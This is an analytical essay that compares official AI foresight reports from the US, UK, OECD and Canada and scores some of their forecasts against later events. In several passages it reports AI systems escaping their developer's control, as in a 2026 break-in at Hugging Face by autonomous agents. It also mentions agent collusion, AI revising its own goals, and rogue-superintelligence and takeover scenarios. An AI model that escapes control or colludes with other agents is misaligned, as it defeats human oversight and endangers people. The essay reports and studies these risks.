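The US National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends* every four years to help each new administration plan. AI comes up once in the 15-page technology chapter of the 2012 edition, *Global Trends 2030*. The analysts hoped AI would help organisations with too much data get the right information to the right people, but thought this highly uncertain. They expected that by 2030 robots might replace all the workers in some factories, but that robots caring for the elderly would manage only specialised tasks. AI did not feature in any of their eight "black swans", the sudden events that would cause the most disruption, which included a solar storm and the collapse of the euro.

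Safety researchers had published the basic argument by then. The British statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines might leave human intelligence far behind, and Omohundro published a paper in 2008 on why AI systems would protect themselves. In November 2012, a month before the council published, newspapers covered the plans for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. But few AI researchers took the danger seriously in 2012, so it is understandable that intelligence analysts left it out.

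The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* (2017) said that existential risks from some new technologies "are real, especially in synthetic biology, genome editing, and AI". It added that without regulatory standards AI was "likely to be inherently dangerous to humans", even if it was less capable than the human mind. This is much stronger than GO-Science's later statement that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential risk from AI. The report also went against the White House's National Science and Technology Council, which had concluded three months earlier that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy.

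The analysts gave no argument for either claim, although good ones were available. Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* in 2014. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities, set out five practical problems, such as how to keep a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when nobody has told it not to.

The National Intelligence Council gave far more space to jobs. It was early to point out that as machines replace workers, income tax revenue will grow more slowly than the economy, or even shrink. A government in GO-Science's 2026 "Transformation Economy" scenario would have the same problem.

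AI finally got its own section in 2021. It takes up about a page and a half of a 12-page chapter and covers jobs, data, privacy, bias and warfare. The existential risk is in a separate paragraph at the end of the chapter, where the National Intelligence Council lists "runaway AI" with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. (It calls these "anthropomorphic" risks, presumably meaning "anthropogenic", or caused by people.)

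All four risks are among the first five entries in Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks. The council cited no source and may have drawn on a similar list by someone else, but nothing in the passage required access to intelligence. The passage also didn't explain how AI might escape human control. By then officials could have read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which explains this for general readers, or Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next century at one in ten.

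The National Intelligence Council built the five scenarios for 2040 in the same edition around the rivalry between the US and China, the health of democracies, and a global food catastrophe. None was built around AI. An official who tested a plan against all five would not have come across a risk from AI that the technology chapter had called existential.

The council also drew a chart of AI's progress from the 1970s to the 2060s. Its examples of existing or near-term AI include spam filters, facial recognition and autonomous vehicles, which each perform one task. The chart was already out of date when the council published it, because ten months earlier OpenAI had described GPT-3, a single model that could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each.

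### Has anyone checked the forecasts?

Before starting on the 2012 edition, the National Intelligence Council commissioned academics to review the first four editions for blind spots and biases, and then held a conference on how to fix them. The reviewers found that the analysts had foreseen the direction of change, such as China's rise and Russia's decline, but had consistently underestimated its speed. They also wanted more attention to crises and sudden changes. The full review was not available when the 2012 edition came out, as the Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030* pointed out, so outsiders had only the council's summary.

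A review of this kind may not be enough. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, a paper from the American research organisation MITRE, warns that experts who critically review their own field's work often draw lessons that are measurably wrong. It recommends scoring the forecasts instead. Forecasters are "calibrated" if events happen about as often as they predict, so about 16 of 20 events they call 80% likely should happen. The paper describes a way to score forecasts that use words instead of numbers, and applies it to ten intelligence products based on open sources. Their forecasts were reasonably well calibrated.

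*Global Trends* is harder to score because it looks far ahead and its forecasts are often vague. James Wirtz and Roger George compared the forecasts in the 2008 report, *Global Trends 2025*, with what had happened since and found several analytical biases, according to *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022). They also complained that scholars and intelligence officers had spent little time working out why some long-range forecasts succeed and others fail.

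*Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), from the political science blog The Monkey Cage, doubts that anyone can forecast much better than chance 15 to 20 years ahead. The council correctly predicted in 1997 that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010, but this is a poor test of foresight because it came true mainly through the US invasion in 2003. These retrospective reviews cover editions from 2008 or earlier, so they are evidence of the analysts' habits and not of their views on AI. But expecting slow change is a serious fault in anyone forecasting AI, and the 2021 chart suggests that the council still did.

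### The end of Global Trends

No public 2025 edition exists to compare with the earlier ones, because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) scrapped both the draft and the group that wrote it. Eliminating the group was part of a much larger staff cut. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reports that ODNI had nearly 2,000 staff in February 2025 and about 1,500 by mid-August, and planned to keep about 1,300.

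Former officials told The New York Times that the report's climate change material had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, rejected ODNI's charge that the series had a political agenda. Neither ODNI nor its critics suggested that AI was the reason for eliminating the report.

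A later administration could revive the series, but it would take time. Analysts worked on each edition for months under one president so that the next president could have it early in the new term. An archived ODNI page still lists the 2021 report as the current edition.

The same reorganisation may also affect AI foresight through IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. The ODNI's *Fact Sheet* directs IARPA to invest in near-term problems rather than long-term concepts that may never be relevant. IARPA had funded research on finding hidden backdoors in AI models and the forecasting tournaments that identified "superforecasters", people who reliably forecast more accurately than others. It is unclear whether such work would count as near-term.

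### Shorter and longer views

US intelligence agencies still publish an annual threat assessment, which deals mainly with current dangers. It has covered AI for at least a decade. In 2016 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told Congress that wider use of AI could increase vulnerability to cyberattack, cause accidents and put people out of work. By 2025 the emphasis had moved to China. The agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the US as the most influential AI power by 2030.

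AI became a major subtheme of the US intelligence threat assessment in March 2026, which covered its use in combat and its economic importance, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The agencies left out disinformation. Seven months earlier, ODNI had cut back its Foreign Malign Influence Center, calling it redundant and accusing it of helping to justify censorship. The timing suggests that the two are connected but doesn't prove it. Disinformation is one of the most widely discussed misuses of generative AI, so its absence from the assessment is weak evidence that the threat has gone away.

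The 2024 edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* looks much further ahead, to 2055. It treats technology as one of six drivers of change, alongside great-power competition, population, climate, economics and inequality, and AI as one of several technologies. This suits planners buying ships and aircraft that will last for decades, because it shows them AI alongside everything else that will affect that equipment. The report is much less useful to an official deciding what to do about frontier models, because several generations of them may arrive before the next edition.

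### What did British officials forecast for 2025?

The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* contains the most testable official forecasts about AI. The government published it in October 2023 alongside the first GO-Science scenarios. It draws on intelligence assessments, new and existing research, and expert advice. It covers generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images or other content, but excludes military uses.

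"Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025", a UK government paper, concluded that generative AI would mostly amplify existing risks and create few new ones, but would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. It ranked digital risks such as fraud and hacking as the most likely and most damaging. It forecast that political risks, such as mass deception, would grow to be as significant as digital ones, and that physical risks would probably rise as companies built AI into infrastructure.

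The paper names six significant risks in more detail:

- faster and more effective cyberattacks
- new weaknesses in organisations that use AI, for example when attackers corrupt its training data or hide instructions in the text it reads
- loss of trust in information
- political manipulation
- careless or insecure use of AI in critical systems
- instructions for weapons, including chemical and biological ones

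Unlike the GO-Science scenarios, the paper uses probabilities. Its terms follow the yardstick that GO-Science printed, where "unlikely" means a chance of 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" 95–100%. This makes the paper much easier to score than *Global Trends*.

The deadline is less clear, because "by 2025" could mean the start or the end of that year, and the paper also refers to "the next 18 months", which would run to April 2025. The table uses the end of 2025, the strictest reading for forecasts that something would not happen.

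| Forecast | Stated probability | Outcome by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress slows | Unlikely (25–35%) | It did not slow |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | They did not, but came within months |
| AI fully automates hacking | Unlikely (25–35%) | Not fully, but close in one campaign |
| Less skilled attackers manage attacks that were once beyond them | Almost certain (95–100%) | Happened |
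| Criminals use AI to increase fraud, ransomware and child abuse images | Highly likely (80–90%) | Happened |
| The need for physical supplies still hinders sophisticated AI-assisted attacks | Almost certain (95–100%) | No known exception |
| AI speeds up fields such as biotechnology and new materials | Realistic possibility (40–50%) | Probably happened in biology |
| Political risks become as significant as digital ones | None given | Probably did not happen |
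| Synthetic media make up much of online content by 2026 | None given ("could") | Probably happened for new articles |

The forecasts about crime were the most useful. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about £20 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, confirmed 1,286 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the same period of 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal with few technical skills who had used its model Claude to write ransomware and sold it for up to $1,200.

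That last case is also a partial exception to another forecast, that criminals would be less likely to succeed in using AI to create novel malware. The seller apparently could not have written the software alone, but the techniques it used were not new.

The forecast came closest to being wrong on hacking. In the largely automated Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people stepped in for only a handful of decisions. The forecast was right under any of the three deadlines, though by a much smaller margin in December 2025 than in April.

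The forecasts were most clearly wrong about politics. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which studies AI and national security, counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the UK's 2024 general election and found no evidence that they had affected the result. AI may still have weakened people's trust in what they see, which is harder to measure. The related forecast about synthetic media was more accurate. Graphite, a marketing company, ran 65,000 web articles through an AI detector and estimated that by late 2024 about half of new articles were mostly AI-written. However, detectors make mistakes, and many of these articles have few readers.

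Overall this is a good record, but many of the forecasts were easy. The paper contains about seven distinct "almost certain" forecasts, including that companies would release larger language models and that there would be some unanticipated risks. All seven seem to have come true. But if the officials were overconfident and such forecasts came true only 80% of the time, all seven would still come true about one time in five (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21), so a perfect score is only modest evidence of skill.

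The UK government doesn't appear to have checked the paper's forecasts against what happened. The only update it lists since publication added the full GO-Science scenarios in April 2025. Checking the forecasts would have taken little effort and helped ministers judge how much weight to give the next set.

### The next forecast, to 2027

The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps defend British networks, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. It judged that AI would almost certainly make hacking more effective and efficient, and expected the most significant development to be AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws. It also warned of a growing divide between organisations that could keep up with these threats and a large number that could not.

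The centre was soon proved right about AI's ability to find flaws, at least for defenders. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that repair software. The finalists' systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and fixed 43. An attacker could use the same ability to find flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Concern about AI-assisted cyberattacks, deepfakes and biological weapons was still increasing in the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*.

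The centre also thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely (a 25–35% chance) before 2027, because skilled people would need to stay involved. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no human attacker directing them. It is debatable whether that attack was "advanced" in the centre's sense, and even if it was, one such attack wouldn't prove the estimate wrong. But the centre's assumption that attacks would need skilled people now looks doubtful.

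### Did secret sources add anything?

The UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the press release for the 2023 papers, mentions intelligence assessments in its second line. Readers could therefore reasonably have expected to learn something not already public about how hostile states and criminals were using AI.

The published paper contains almost no material from intelligence or defence reports. It describes criminals, terrorists, activists and lone actors, but does not name any hostile state or discuss any state's use of AI against Britain. It gives no cases or sources for its judgements. Its charts show how quickly apps gained users, who builds AI systems and how much computing power those systems need, all of which outsiders can find out. The UK Government also concedes that governments will "highly likely not have full insight into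 private sector progress", so officials expected to know less than the companies about what frontier models can do.

An open study using interviews and published work reached similar conclusions at about the same time. *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, by Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, came from the same Turing Institute centre and drew on more than 50 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It found that generative AI could amplify digital, physical and political security risks, the same three groups that the government used. The study wasn't fully independent of the government's work, because Alexander Babuta, who led the centre, was on the panel that reviewed the government's main discussion paper.

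The most specific public evidence about attackers has come from AI companies, which can see how people use their models. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI named five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that had used OpenAI's models, and described what each group did with them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the US Senate in July 2023 that within two to three years AI might help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. British officials published a more cautious version of this warning three months later.

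American reports follow a similar pattern. The US intelligence agencies' 2025 judgement about China's aims for 2030 closely matches a plan that the Chinese government published in 2017. *Global Trends* was never meant to summarise secret intelligence, and the National Intelligence Council states that the 2021 edition is not the official coordinated view of the intelligence agencies. In its *GT 2040 Acknowledgements*, the council thanks 14 outside bodies for research, including RAND, Brookings and Oxford Economics. None of the 14 specialised in AI safety.

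The agencies' best defence is that they had to remove the details. An intelligence officer who has read intercepted messages between fraudsters can publish the conclusion but not the messages. The conclusion may still be useful, because readers learn that someone who has seen the secret evidence agrees with the public evidence. For example, safety researchers mainly worried about biological weapons could have learned from the 2023 paper that British officials expected fraud and hacking to do more damage in the short term. This was new information about official priorities, and the officials' expectation turned out to be correct. But readers had to take it on trust, and they couldn't tell whether a given judgement rested on intelligence or on press reports.

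### Harm without an attacker

The 2023 paper defines a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent", a natural definition for a security service, whose job is to watch people. The paper defines risk more broadly, and it includes careless use, overreliance on a few suppliers, and AI systems that behave unpredictably. But it has much less about accidents than about threats.

Janjeva and colleagues gave accidents more attention. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights unintended risks to national security in generative AI*, they warned that organisations could harm national security by experimenting badly with AI, trusting its answers too much or rushing to adopt it for fear of missing out. Those organisations include government departments, so an agency that looks only for enemies will tend to overlook the harm they could do.

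Harm to ordinary users was another gap. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself. Officials had predicted that unforeseen risks would emerge. Emotional dependence on chatbots was arguably one, and it involves no attacker and often no malfunction that an engineer would recognise.

The paper that used intelligence and gave probabilities left out loss of control almost entirely, partly because the UK Government covered it in the main discussion paper. As a result, ministers could read that fully automated hacking had a 25–35% chance by 2025, but they had no comparable figure for an AI system escaping its developer's control. In July 2026 both happened in the same incident, which involved no hostile state, criminal or terrorist for an intelligence agency to watch.

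## What did the OECD and other governments' exercises contribute?

The OECD gave governments a common way to describe how capable AI might be by 2030, but left harm out of its scenarios. An earlier OECD exercise, from 2024, ranked risks that were mostly already familiar. In Canada, security officials spent a day discussing five scenarios that drew heavily on safety research. Three of the scenarios were about superintelligence. The discussion added a viewpoint missing from the American reports, that of a country that expects others to build the most powerful AI.

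### Four speeds of progress

Hobbs and colleagues based the OECD's February 2026 scenarios on published research, interviews with nine experts and data on past trends. Theirs is a working paper, so it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves after 2025:

- **Progress Stalls:** AI in 2030 is much like AI in 2025. It handles short, clearly defined tasks and still makes things up.
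- **Progress Slows:** AI is a useful assistant that can do jobs lasting hours or days, but people have to define the job and check important decisions.
- **Progress Continues:** AI completes many professional tasks that would take a person a month, as long as the work is entirely digital.
- **Progress Accelerates:** AI matches or surpasses people at mental work, and pursues broad goals that it can revise as circumstances change.

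To make the four comparable, the paper scores each on the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales on which 5 is roughly human level. The last row gives the length of software task that AI completes about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

| Ability in 2030 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
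| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition (checking its own reasoning) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Software task length | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |

The "Stalls" scores are the same as the OECD's scores for the best systems of late 2024. Language and social interaction score the same in "Slows" and "Continues", so a more fluent chatbot is poor evidence of which of those two scenarios is happening. The other seven abilities each score one point higher in "Continues", so an official would learn more by watching those.

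The task lengths extend METR's measurements. The "Stalls" scenario doubles the 2025 figure of about 2 hours once. "Continues" keeps doubling it every seven months, which allows about eight doublings by mid-2030 and gives 2 × 2⁸ = 512 hours, or 21 days, close to the published 24. The figures match only if a "day" means 24 hours of labour. In eight-hour working days, the published figure would be 72, or more than three months in an ordinary job. "Slows" makes each doubling take 30% longer, and "Accelerates" makes each one 10% faster.

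AI had already passed the "Stalls" figure when the paper came out. METR's measurement for February 2026 was 12 hours, three times what the scenario allows for 2030. The paper's evidence was collected only up to October 2025, which partly explains the mismatch. The paper also notes that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau, so a stall at a higher level remains possible. GO-Science cited the paper four months later but included no scenario in which AI stays at its current level.

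Each scenario also has two variants in which some abilities develop faster or slower than the rest. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems reason well but can't reliably learn anything after training. The idea for these variants may have come from the OECD's advisers. At a meeting in June 2024, one expert asked for "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically and old problems remain (OECD, 2024). In the variant "AI as a Narrow Tool", AI gets better at coding and proving theorems while general progress stalls. This anticipates some of AI's work in mathematics in 2026, but the variant doesn't fit well because AI agents have improved too much.

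### Why did the OECD keep all four open?

AI progress could stall if its usual sources run out. Developers have improved models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data, and Hobbs and colleagues found some signs that this was bringing smaller gains than developers had expected. Developers also train models to reason on problems with checkable answers, but the skill may not carry over to messier work. However, researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

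Whether AI progress slows or continues depends largely on money. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used about 100 times as much computing power as the one before, and investors may eventually refuse to pay for the next one. In 2025, however, Goldman Sachs expected the five highest-spending American companies to invest $736 billion over two years. Researchers estimated that a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030.

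Acceleration depends on whether AI can speed up AI research, and trials with programmers have had mixed results. Programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company completed 26% more tasks with AI assistants. In another trial, AI slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although they believed it had made them faster. METR provided more direct evidence in November 2026, when it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate covers only one company, but the OECD's "Accelerates" scenario looks more plausible now than when it was published.

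Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to discount any of the scenarios or their variants, one of which is superintelligence. GO-Science used the same standard for existential risk in 2023, and almost any future could meet it. The experts' expectations are more informative. Most of what they expected for 2030 fell within "Slows" and "Continues", though they had little confidence in their predictions. The paper assigned no probabilities, but a reader can reasonably treat these expectations as a rough guide to likelihood.

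Earlier, in 2024, the OECD had planned a forecasting exercise with the company Hypermind to compare AI experts' probabilities with those of superforecasters, who do not need to know much about AI.

### Capability first, harm later

In its summary of the paper by Hobbs and colleagues, the OECD describes the scenarios as a baseline for analysing future developments and their impacts. Hobbs and colleagues described what AI could do and left others to analyse the consequences.

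There is a good argument for a scale that measures only problem-solving ability. GO-Science's "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" scenarios contain the same AI but end very differently, so a given level of capability doesn't determine how much harm AI does. A neutral scale may also be easier for governments to agree on, since both sides of the OECD's debate over artificial general intelligence could use it. At the June 2024 meeting, some of the OECD's experts wanted a separate programme of work on the technology, including the risk that people would lose control of it. Others thought the subject already got too much attention, and one argued that large technology companies often promoted it to attract funding.

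The drawback is clearest in "Progress Accelerates", where AI systems reflect on their goals and revise them. The OECD's paper classes this as an advanced skill that contributes to a system's top rating. A safety researcher would ask whether people would still want the revised goals, and whether they could correct the system if they didn't, but an official who read only the paper might not think to ask these questions.

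The paper mainly gives officials a common scale, with worked examples, for discussing how far AI might advance. It identifies no new risks, and could not have. Most of its evidence, including METR's task data, comes from other people's work, but its nine interviews are new.

### From the OECD to the International AI Safety Report

The scenarios reached a much larger audience through the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It includes all four, in a version prepared with the OECD that gives each a short description, an explanation of how it might come about and a historical parallel. The parallel for a stall is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose until about 1960 and then levelled off at 500 knots, and the parallel for acceleration is DNA sequencing. The report omits the indicator scores and the eight variants, so its shorter version of the scenarios does not cover superintelligence.

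This is a rare case of official foresight informing a document about AI safety, since ideas have mostly passed from safety research to official foresight. But safety researchers had already helped shape the OECD's paper. Five members of the Safety Report's writing team gave the paper's authors input, and the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, was one of the nine experts the authors interviewed.

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has since summarised the range of possible progress to 2030, and credited it to the Safety Report, on its *International AI safety report 2026* page.

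Neither document connects the scenarios to particular harms. The Safety Report covers risks in a separate chapter, divided into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. Officials would have to work out for themselves which risks would matter most if progress slowed.

### How the OECD ranked 131 possibilities

The OECD had dealt with harm more directly in an earlier exercise. Its Expert Group on AI Futures, announced in July 2023, grew to more than 65 members. Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein of Germany's Federal Chancellery led the group.

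OECD staff first compiled 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions from research, discussions and members' suggestions, for a total of 131 items. According to the OECD (2024) summary of the group's September 2023 meeting, members rated each item from 0 to 10 for importance and for "actionability", meaning how much like-minded governments could do about it. Staff also measured how much members disagreed on each item.

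The importance score combined the size of an effect with its probability, so an expert could give the same score to a nearly certain mild harm and an unlikely catastrophe. Readers couldn't tell from the score alone whether the expert thought the effect would be large or just likely.

To describe desirable and undesirable futures, staff then selected items that ranked in the top fifth for importance and scored in the top half of the scale for actionability. A risk that experts rated 9 for importance but 3 for actionability would have dropped out. This is a sensible way to find useful policies but a poor way to look for dangers, because governments may be able to do least about the worst ones.

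Some members suspected a different bias, that people gave higher ratings to things they already understood. They thought this might explain why some AI safety items had done well. If they were right, the survey would tend to confirm what was already well known, a serious weakness in an exercise about the future.

By June 2024 the group had revised its list to 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options, and had picked ten priorities of each kind. The final report, the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), came out that November. Its priority risks include:

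- increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation, disinformation and fraud, and the harm they do to democracy
- concentration of power
- incidents in critical systems
- greater inequality and poverty

The ten risks also include two of the safety community's main concerns: competition that leads developers to neglect safety, and poor methods for aligning AI with human values. The priority benefits include faster scientific progress, and the policies include clearer liability rules, "red lines" for AI and more investment in safety.

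None of the risks listed here was new in 2024. The method made new ones unlikely, because staff gathered items that people had already thought of and kept the most popular. The ratings are new but limited evidence of what a mixed group of specialists thought governments should worry about. The report also presented alignment to officials from dozens of countries, in the same list as fraud and poverty.

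### "Artificial intelligence runs wild"

*Disruptions on the Horizon*, a 2024 report by the Canadian government's foresight body, Policy Horizons Canada, included AI among 35 possible disruptions to society, the economy, the environment, politics and health. About 500 officials, foresight experts and others judged each one's likelihood, impact and timing, and which disruptions would make others more likely.

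KION546 reported that "Artificial intelligence runs wild" ranked sixth, just behind "Billionaires run the world", and that respondents expected it in about six years. Despite its title, the entry is mostly about AI spreading faster than society can understand or regulate it. AI's ability to produce realistic and divisive material also contributed to the top-ranked disruption, in which people can no longer tell what is true.

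Unlike the UK and OECD scenarios, the survey gives likelihoods, but these need some caution. The respondents were unpaid volunteers, according to a government answer to Parliament on openparliament.ca, so they may not be typical of Canadian officials. The 35 disruptions came from a literature review, interviews, workshops and the body's continuing work, according to the same answer. As with the OECD's list, people were choosing among ideas already in circulation.

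The question about links between disruptions was the most original part of the exercise because it made the search for combinations systematic. An official can use the answers to ask, for example, whether widespread disinformation would make it harder to respond to a cyberattack. The report also reached people who worked on health or ecosystems and had no particular reason to read about AI.

Canada followed with a more specialised project involving several departments. The project's first report, Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI policy considerations* (2025), set out ten insights into how AI's abilities, adoption and use might develop.

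### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss AI and national security. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada led two of the discussion groups.

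The government had a substantial role, but the report is CIGI's. Cass-Beggs and da Mota adapted the scenarios in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026) from a background paper that participants had received beforehand, and they warn that participants and their organisations may not agree with the contents. Cass-Beggs used to run strategic foresight at the OECD, another sign that the field is small.

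Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five possible rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three arrangements of leading developers (many, two rivals or one). This gives 30 futures, close to GO-Science's 32 in 2023. GO-Science then removed the futures its experts found implausible, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them. They argue that even a 5% chance of superintelligence within five years would be too large to ignore.

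| Scenario for 2030 | State of AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, but in wide use | Criminals and terrorists misuse it |
| Precarious Precipice | Just short of human level in some key abilities | People gradually lose their role in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences that people control | War between their owners |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence that people control | Global tyranny |
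| Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence) | Superintelligence that nobody controls | Human extinction |

The paper calls it "highly unrealistic" to assume that anyone could control a superintelligence built by 2030, but it bases two scenarios on that assumption because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. This is a good reason to include an unlikely future, and choosing scenarios by plausibility alone would overlook it. The assumption also allows the paper to describe lasting domination by whoever owns the technology, a risk that GO-Science left out of its routes to catastrophe in 2023.

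Cass-Beggs and da Mota assumed that weaker AI would be easier to control, so they selected no future in which AI short of human level is generally uncontrollable. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 roughly fit that missing category. The report does mention loss of control over such agents. Workshop participants had also raised "autonomous agent collusion" as a way for attacks to happen 16 months before the break-in, although this wasn't public until the report came out in 2026.

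### Where the Canadian ideas came from

Unlike GO-Science, Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, and they credit safety researchers for most of their main dangers. They take the idea of a gradual loss of human influence from a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. For tyranny, they cite work by Tom Davidson and others on how a small group could use AI to seize power. For extinction, they cite Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. None of the main dangers is new by the test used here.

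The participants' comments are more original than the scenarios. They worried that automation would permanently destroy human expertise, a concern Bainbridge had partly anticipated in 1983. They also worried about people forming one-sided emotional attachments to AI, and several thought these attachments could make individuals and whole societies vulnerable in ways that nobody was studying enough. The 2023 British forecasts did not include emotional dependence.

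In the "AI Stall" discussion, participants listed foreign interference through private AI companies and falling behind through slow adoption among the dangers. Together, these create a dilemma for a country without leading AI companies of its own. Slow adoption would weaken it, but adopting foreign AI quickly would give foreign companies more opportunities to interfere. This combination would count as new, but the report does not connect the two dangers, and writers on technological sovereignty had already made similar points about telecoms equipment.

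The workshop's clearest contribution was getting intelligence officials to discuss rogue superintelligence, which public intelligence reports had barely explained. Participants considered responses including destroying electronics worldwide with electromagnetic pulses, which they recognised would cause mass starvation. One person observed that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks". The report also recommends stopping anyone from building artificial general intelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable, which goes much further than anything in the British scenarios.

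### Do countries that don't build frontier AI see different risks?

The Canadian participants foresaw much the same catastrophes as American intelligence agencies. The agencies mostly ask whether a rival will overtake the United States, while the Canadians asked what would happen to a country that could not win the race. Canada has AI companies and some very prominent researchers, but the leading models come mainly from the United States and China. The participants listed "middle powers caught between competing geopolitical blocs" among their main risks.

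Workshop participants discussed American and Chinese control of a single superintelligence separately. Some called Chinese control "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and nobody in that discussion identified a benefit. They were less alarmed by American control because the United States was an ally. Canada has more reason to plan around another country's goodwill than a country that builds frontier AI does. When someone asked what Canada should do if the United States stopped being an ally, some thought the pragmatic answer was to hope to be on America's good side when it developed superintelligence.

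The remedies also differ. Cass-Beggs and da Mota rely heavily on international agreements, and suggest that if the AI powers won't cooperate, other governments should lay the foundations for agreements those powers could join later. They even argue that citizens of established democracies might be safer if several rival military powers jointly controlled the most powerful AI, since each could stop the others from seizing it. A government that expected to control that AI alone would probably find this much less attractive.

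The contrast has exceptions. The OECD's group, which had a co-chair from IBM, also made concentration of power a priority, and GO-Science made dependence on American companies central to one scenario even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Members of the OECD group also raised the more basic inequality between regions with enormous computing power and regions with almost none. Canada's view of China was close to that of the United States, so alliances may shape what officials fear as much as who builds the models does.

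One workshop in one allied country is weak evidence for a general rule. Countries outside the American alliance system would provide a better test. Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia commented on the OECD's 2026 scenarios, but the paper covers only capabilities, so it doesn't show which harms they expect.

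## Did any risk appear in official work first, and what was left out?

One risk may have appeared in official work first. In 2026 the Government Office for Science suggested that more secure AI could put more people out of work, because employers would trust it with more tasks. The five other risks in the British reports that seemed likely to be new have clear predecessors, mostly in economics, political science and AI ethics. Both editions leave out the risk of a person or group using AI to seize power, and they hardly ever present the British state as a source of harm.

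| Candidate | New risk? | New combination? | New evidence? | New audience? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: governments neglect safety after AI disappoints | No | No | No | Plausibly |
| 2023: firms hide their AI and regulators miss it | No | Possibly, but thin | No | Plausibly |
| 2023: public backlash forfeits AI's benefits | No | No | A little | Unlikely |
| 2026: profits go abroad while Britain bears the job losses | No | No | Not yet | Unlikely |
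| 2026: access to the best AI depends on alliances | No | No | No | Unlikely |
| 2026: secure AI displaces more workers | No | Possibly | No | Plausibly |

"Possibly" means only that the best-known earlier works do not make the point.

### Three warnings from 2023

In the scenario "AI Disappoints", the technology improves slowly and the public loses interest. GO-Science warned that a slowdown could "cause policy makers to deprioritise the issue" of regulating AI. For example, a department might close its AI team in 2028 because chatbots still make mistakes. If researchers then found a much better design in 2031, nobody in the department would know how to test it.

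The economist Anthony Downs described this pattern in 1972, using pollution as the example. The public becomes alarmed about a problem, learns what a solution would cost and gets bored, while most of the problem remains. In writing on AI safety, Bostrom argued in 2014 that a history of false alarms would discredit anyone who warned about a truly dangerous system. GO-Science applied an old idea to AI, but it addressed the right readers, the people who might lose interest.

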